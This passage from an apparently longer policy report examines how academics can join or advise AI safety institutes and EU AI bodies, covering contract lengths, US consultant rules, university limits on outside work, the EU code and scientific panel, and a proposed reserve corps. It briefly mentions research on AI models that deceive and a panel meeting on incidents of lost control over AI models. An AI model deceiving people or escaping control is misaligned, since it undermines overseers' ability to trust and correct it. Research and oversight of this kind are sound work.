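| Length of temporary posts | Loans of up to two years, extendable to four | 24 months for the specialists it hired by exception in 2025 | Usually six years at most |
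| Changes of name | Two | One | None |

UK AISI has no firmer legal basis than CAISI, but it has had steadier support. A Conservative government founded it, and the Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept it and gave it more money. Reich saw its February 2025 name change as mere branding. Its chief scientist and chief technology officer have both left those posts. An academic considering UK AISI therefore has more reason to worry about a two-year contract not being renewed than about the institute closing.

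The EU AI Office has the strongest legal basis of the three, because the AI Act requires the Commission to carry out its supervision through the Office. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to amend the Act to remove that duty.

The people who work there are less secure than the Office itself. The Commission employs many of its specialists on temporary contracts, which EU staff rules generally limit to six years in total. Anyone who wants to stay longer normally has to pass a competition to become a permanent official. Six years is far longer than most universities will hold a job open, so an academic who wanted to serve the full term would probably have to resign from their university.

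### The case for change and short terms

Job security in government matters little to a tenured professor who wants to return to their university in two years. A 24-month post at UK AISI is about as long as many universities allow for leave, and if the post closes early, the professor returns to a paid job sooner. The risk of early closure falls mainly on postdocs and on people who resign from their jobs to join.

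Upheaval also creates vacancies, and CAISI needs a permanent director. Its acting head, Raman, is a former academic. In November 2026 New York became the first state to start its own AI testing programme, at Binghamton University, with contributions from more than 80 scientists. The programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, so for now it cannot replace a federal body that tests unreleased models.

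There is also a democratic argument for change. Voters who elect a government with different views on AI can reasonably expect its agencies to adopt those views, and an institute that no minister could redirect would keep pursuing the last government's priorities. Closer ties to the White House could also bring CAISI more influence and money.

Obernolte accepts that priorities change but argues that it is "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Testing methods take years to develop, and the people who know them leave when an agency keeps having to start over.

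A government can change direction without breaking its promises to the people it has recruited. The NSF planned to let most temporary appointments run to their agreed end dates, which gave rotators and universities some time to plan, whereas Burns had only a few days. Test results need more protection than priorities do. Critics of CAISI's new reporting lines fear that officials could alter or play down its findings to suit the technology industry. ABC News gives no example of this, but the possibility may deter academics, whose careers depend on other researchers trusting their results.

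## Advising government while staying at a university

An academic who advises government from a university depends much less on whether an institute survives than one who joins it. The university keeps paying the salary, the students keep their supervisor, and a change of director in Washington has little effect on the adviser. Each way of advising avoids some of the barriers to a full-time move but not others.

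| Route | Barriers it removes or lowers | Barriers that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Part-time US appointment | Resignation, long leave, the university's signature on a loan | Conflict rules, vetting, university limits on outside work |
| Committee or panel | Relocation, teaching cover, most of the pay cut | Little or no pay, conflict rules, slow selection |
| Informal advice | Nearly all hiring rules | No pay, little credit towards tenure |
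| Commissioned or joint research | The gap in publications, the need for leave | Slow contracts, a narrow range of topics |
| Reserve corps (proposed) | Delays in hiring and vetting during an emergency | The university's need for the same people |

### Part-time appointments in the United States

Nearly all US agencies can appoint outside specialists as experts or consultants without competitive hiring. The agency appoints the academic directly, so the university doesn't have to sign an agreement, as it does when it lends an academic to the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, pay cannot exceed the top base rate of the General Schedule, about $163,000 a year in 2025, or roughly $625 a day. Academics can waive this pay and keep drawing their university salaries.

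The main restriction on consultant appointments is that an agency may not use them for work its regular employees do or to cover a staff shortage. CAISI's employees test AI models, so it could not easily appoint a professor as a consultant to run more of the same tests, even if it were short of staff. It could ask the professor to design a kind of test that nobody there knows how to build. Consultants can lead a project, but they cannot supervise federal employees or make final policy decisions.

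A consultant who works only when called can stay indefinitely. One with regular hours is appointed for a year at a time, and the appointment can be renewed if the work takes no more than 1,040 hours a year, which is half of a full-time job. A consultant who works more than that normally has to stop after two years.

Some agencies have made little use of this power. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, had nine unpaid experts and consultants in fiscal 2021. Its inspector general found no documented process for identifying or recruiting them.

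A second kind of appointment, under Schedule A, is only for faculty at accredited colleges and universities. It covers scientific, professional or analytical work for up to 130 working days a year. CAISI could use it to add a professor to its testing team, because Schedule A generally doesn't bar appointees from duplicating the work of regular staff. But the agency has to pay the professor, and a postdoc may not count as faculty.

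An agency can make either kind of appointee a special government employee if it expects, before the person starts, that they will work no more than 130 of the next 365 days. Special government employees face somewhat looser ethics rules than regular officials. For example, they can collect a university salary for days when the government also pays them, and they have more freedom to accept outside payment for teaching, speaking and writing. The basic conflict-of-interest rule still applies to them.

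Universities may interpret the ethics rules more strictly than the government does. According to the Institute for Law & AI, MIT's lawyers tell staff that if they do substantial work on a matter as special government employees, they can't have any involvement in it after they return, not just that they can't represent others. A cautious professor might therefore turn down a short government job to protect a research project that the law would have let them continue.

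### University limits on outside work

Most American universities limit how much full-time faculty can work for others. The limits vary, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, but one day a week is common. The table shows how many days that would leave for government, assuming a 39-week academic year and a 13-week summer. Professors on nine-month salaries can work for others during any part of the summer that a grant does not pay for.

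| Professor's pay | Days in the academic year | Days in summer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-month salary, no summer grant | 39 | 65 | 104 |
| Nine-month salary, two months paid by a grant | 39 | 22 | 61 |
| Twelve-month salary | 39 | 13 | 52 |

Without some leave from the university, none of these professors could work the full 130 days that federal rules allow. The one with a free summer comes closest and could earn about $65,000 at the maximum consultant's rate, on top of the university salary. Pay is therefore a much smaller barrier to part-time work than to a full-time move, at least for people without large consulting or grant income.

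Time is a bigger problem, because the 104 days amount to just under five months of full-time work. If the job takes four months to learn, as in the earlier example, the professor would spend most of the first year's days learning it. A consultant who returned for a second and third year would be far more useful, provided the staff and procedures had not changed too much. Most of the days also fall in summer, so if a company released a new model in October, the professor could give the agency only one day a week.

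### Committees and informal advice

Informal advice needs the least paperwork. An official calls a professor, who usually answers without pay. According to the Federation of American Scientists, such advice is unlikely to count towards a university's limit on consulting, but it may count towards a broader limit on outside activities. Informal advising suits professors whose salaries come from the university better than researchers whose salaries come from grants, who cannot normally charge the hours to a grant.

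The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 makes group advice more complicated. A committee that gives a US agency collective recommendations normally needs a charter and a balanced membership, and must meet in public unless the agency can justify closing the meeting. These rules make it harder for an agency to take advice only from people who already support it, but they are poorly suited to discussions of an unreleased AI model.

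Agencies can avoid setting up a formal committee if they keep a study group small and ask it for knowledge rather than recommendations about a particular programme. In 2022 the National Science Foundation funded such a group through the National Bureau of Economic Research, a non-profit. Its leaders, Jorge Guzman of Columbia University and Scott Stern of MIT, convened economists and officials who were designing a regional innovation programme. The group met regularly that autumn, and several of the academics then wrote a paper. A similar group on AI testing would give assistant professors something to show a tenure committee.

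Officials who want to discuss secret plans may ask the academic to sign a confidentiality agreement. The university office that handles research contracts may have to approve it first, so a conversation that officials wanted this week could take much longer to arrange.

British departments increasingly use "colleges of experts", pools of specialists whom officials can consult as needed. Members can often take part remotely, and departments can pay those who do more intensive work. McAlary and colleagues report that some departments invite former policy fellows to join, which lets officials keep using what the fellows learned on secondment. However, departments often reshape or close their advisory groups when priorities change, so an adviser's influence may last no longer than a secondee's.

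### The academics who led the drafting of the EU code

The EU let outside experts lead the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gave them far more influence than an ordinary committee has. The code sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts, many of them academics, chaired or vice-chaired the four working groups, and more than 1,400 people took part, according to the European Commission.

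The AI Office first planned to draft the code behind closed doors but changed course after public and political pressure, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Experts could apply to become chairs. The Office chose the chairs for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests in the outcome, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

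A professor limited to one day a week of outside work would have struggled to keep up with the chairs' workload. The European Commission reported that the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft alone. Spending 15 minutes on each would take almost 90 hours, or more than two working weeks. The chairs also held workshops with AI companies and presented their work to national officials twice within two weeks.

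It is unclear who, if anyone, paid the chairs for this time. This matters because the role excluded people with a financial interest in AI companies. If the Commission paid nothing, only people with a supportive employer or independent means could afford to take the role, which would favour senior academics at rich universities.

Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for debate on constitutional law, argued while the code was still being drafted that the process lacked structured rules and democratic safeguards. It also argued that many of the academics in charge had no legal expertise or experience of writing technical standards. This second criticism is only partly fair, since the group included professors of law. The concern about accountability is stronger, because the AI Office uses the code to judge whether companies comply with the law, yet the chairs were neither elected representatives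 nor officials answerable to a minister.

The drafting still made good use of academics who would never have moved to Brussels. The timetable was public, the drafts were open to comment, and the chairs' main task was to write. Four of the 13, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, have since joined the AI Act's scientific panel.

### The AI Act's scientific panel

The 60 experts on the EU's scientific panel advise the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose AI. Most work in academia, according to the European Commission. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is an Irish professor who leads the panel while keeping his post at the University of Cambridge.

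The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to have a doctorate in a relevant field or equivalent experience, and a record of research on AI or its effects. It also asked for expertise in at least one of eight areas. Most are technical, such as cybersecurity and measuring computing power, but the list also includes companies' risk-management policies and risks to fundamental rights, which legal scholars study.

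The panel is open to some people whom the AI Office could not normally hire. Up to a fifth of its members can come from outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus three other countries). Eleven members come from outside it, from countries including the United States, Canada, China and Australia.

Selection was slow, even for a part-time role. The Commission accepted applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025 but did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The wait was easier on applicants than a slow job offer would have been, because they did not have to arrange leave or find someone to teach their courses.

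Panel members cannot work for, or have a contract with, any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models if the tie could affect their independence. They must also declare their interests from the past five years, including research funding their institution received from organisations with an interest in the panel's work. A past grant from Google does not automatically exclude a professor, but the declarations are public.

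*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) lets the Commission appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors for each task. The Commission pays them only if the AI Office requested the task. Other members can claim travel costs but receive no fee for attending meetings or commenting on drafts. Even if the Office requested five tasks at once and gave each to different people, 45 of the 60 members would be unpaid.

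The panel can also act without a request. Its strongest power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a concrete risk across the EU or meets the legal test for systemic risk. An alert can lead the Commission to use its enforcement powers. Members are paid for answering the Office's questions but not for preparing alerts on their own initiative.

The EU has a second, larger body, the Advisory Forum, with 174 members from academia, civil society and industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). An academic probably has less influence there, because the forum exists to collect the views of many interests.

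### Joint and commissioned research

Research contracts let academics help government through work that their universities already reward. In *Growing and Retaining AI Talent for the United States Government*, Raff (2018) argued that funding a university laboratory gives an agency access to a professor it would struggle to keep as an employee, and to students it might later hire. Raff, who worked for the government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, advised agencies to have their own staff work alongside the students, because an agency that only pays for the research misses many of these benefits.

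UK AISI has run joint projects with university researchers. These usually last four to six months, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Academic Engagement*, which dates from before the institute changed its name. Early partners included Sergey Levine at the University of California, Berkeley, who worked on reducing deception by AI models, and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University, who studied ways to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Applicants sent a CV, a list of publications and a 500-word proposal, and the institute decided case by case whether to provide money or computing power.

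The institute planned to share the results publicly, often in joint papers, so the projects avoided the gap in publications that makes a government job risky for assistant professors. The call covered only technical work, which made the projects of little use to scholars of law or politics.

The institute's grants reach more disciplines. Its first round of systemic safety grants, announced in October 2024, offered up to £200,000 each for about 20 projects on protecting society from AI risks. The Alignment Project, launched with partners in July 2025, offered between £50,000 and £1 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Unlike an unpaid committee seat, a £200,000 grant could pay a postdoc for two years or more.

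Commissioning research can still be slow. McAlary and colleagues found that many departments now prefer to build up their own teams of analysts, partly because government procurement is cumbersome. They suggest adding more universities to the lists of pre-approved suppliers, which can make procurement easier. The Evaluation and Trial Advice Panel, which gives British officials brief expert help with evaluating policies, avoids the usual procurement process. UK AISI could use a similar panel to get a legal scholar's opinion in days.

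Some countries have put much of the work of their AI safety institutes in universities and research bodies. Singapore invested S$50 million in a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 and made it the country's AI safety institute in 2024. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, a non-profit research organisation, oversees the projects that academics propose, while the National Research Council runs those that the government chooses.

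Researchers who advise government from a university avoid several barriers because they stay on university pay, can keep publishing, and don't need to have a secondment negotiated. But a university centre is further from ministers than a team inside government, and it cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Officials still have to turn its findings into policy.

### A reserve corps for emergencies

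Part-time appointments and research contracts take time to arrange. The Institute for Law & AI therefore proposes a National AI Reserve Corps for the United States. The government would vet experts from universities, companies and non-profits in advance and call them up in a crisis, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack or the theft of a powerful model. Most reservists would be technical specialists, but one of the institute's eight categories of expertise includes risk governance.

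Reservists would keep their jobs and train together, perhaps twice a year alongside the big AI conferences. When called up, they would become special government employees for up to 130 days a year. The government would pay them at roughly its normal rates, and their employers could top this up. The institute also wants them to have job protections similar to those of military reservists.

The proposal gives no total cost. A rough estimate could assume a corps of 200 members who each train six days a year at $625 a day, security clearances at $5,000 each, and an office of ten people to run the corps at $250,000 each.

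| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training pay | $750,000 |
| Security clearances, first year | $1,000,000 |
| Office staff | $2,500,000 |
| Total before any call-up | $4,250,000 |
| Calling up 50 people for 30 days | $937,500 |

Even excluding travel, secure computers and the exercises, the total is more than two-fifths of CAISI's annual budget, and most of it would go toward preparing for an event that might not happen. A corps of this size would be expensive for CAISI to fund alone, though cheap for the federal government as a whole.

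Choosing a host is also difficult. The White House has prestige, but a new administration could easily drop the scheme. The Department of Energy has many scientists but does not specialise in emergencies. Homeland Security specialises in them, but several researchers at AI companies told the institute they would be less willing to work there. NIST understands the technology best, through CAISI, but has little money or experience of crises.

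Former officials warned the institute that civilian reserves tend to coordinate poorly, because their members come from different organisations and may not know who is in charge. Joint exercises would help, though busy academics might skip them. Vetting can also go out of date, since a professor who later joins an AI company may have a conflict of interest by the time the government calls them up.

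The hardest objection, as with IPA loans, is that universities may refuse to release people in a crisis. The institute itself finds it hard to imagine a university agreeing to lose a large share of its AI faculty at short notice. Job protections modelled on those for military reservists would limit a university's power to refuse, but a head of department could still discourage people from joining. The corps could reduce the problem by taking no more than two or three people from any department and paying for replacement teaching during a call-up. Reservists would also be easier to spare in July than in October.

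Contracts are a partial alternative to the corps. An agency could keep a university team on retainer, with clearances in place, and pay only for the hours it used. Such a contract often takes several months to set up, but the agency can then place an order within weeks. The corps would be faster in an emergency, and joint training would make its members easier to fit into a government team.

### Access to confidential information and influence on timing

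Outside advisers are weakest when the evidence is secret or officials have to decide quickly. The rules of the EU's scientific panel show how hard it is to give outsiders confidential information, even when the law provides for it. If a rapporteur needs a company's documents, at least a third of the panel, or 20 members, must support the request. The AI Office can refuse it, for example to protect trade secrets. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors see the documents.

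At least 31 panel members must vote for an alert. If an alert relied on confidential documents that only three members had seen, at least 28 others would have to vote for it on their colleagues' word. Restricting access is reasonable, since a leak could make companies less willing to cooperate, but it makes the panel better at judging public evidence than at finding a hidden problem.

Vetting advisers in advance would help. McAlary and colleagues suggest that British departments should be able to get basic clearance quickly for academics they need on a project. Basic clearance would let academics see more of what officials are discussing, though not the most sensitive test results.

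Officials normally decide when to consult an outsider, and may do so only after ruling out the best options. The chairs of the EU code avoided this problem because they wrote the drafts themselves. The scientific panel has had at least one chance to advise on an urgent problem. On 9 October 2026, four months after its appointment, it held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. The meeting does not show whether the panel's advice changed what the AI Office did.

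Advising from a university suits some AI-governance work very well. A law professor can comment on a draft code or propose a standard for reporting incidents without seeing anything secret, and can criticise the result in public. Agencies could make outside advice more useful by telling advisers months ahead which decisions are coming, so that a professor with one free day a week has time to prepare.
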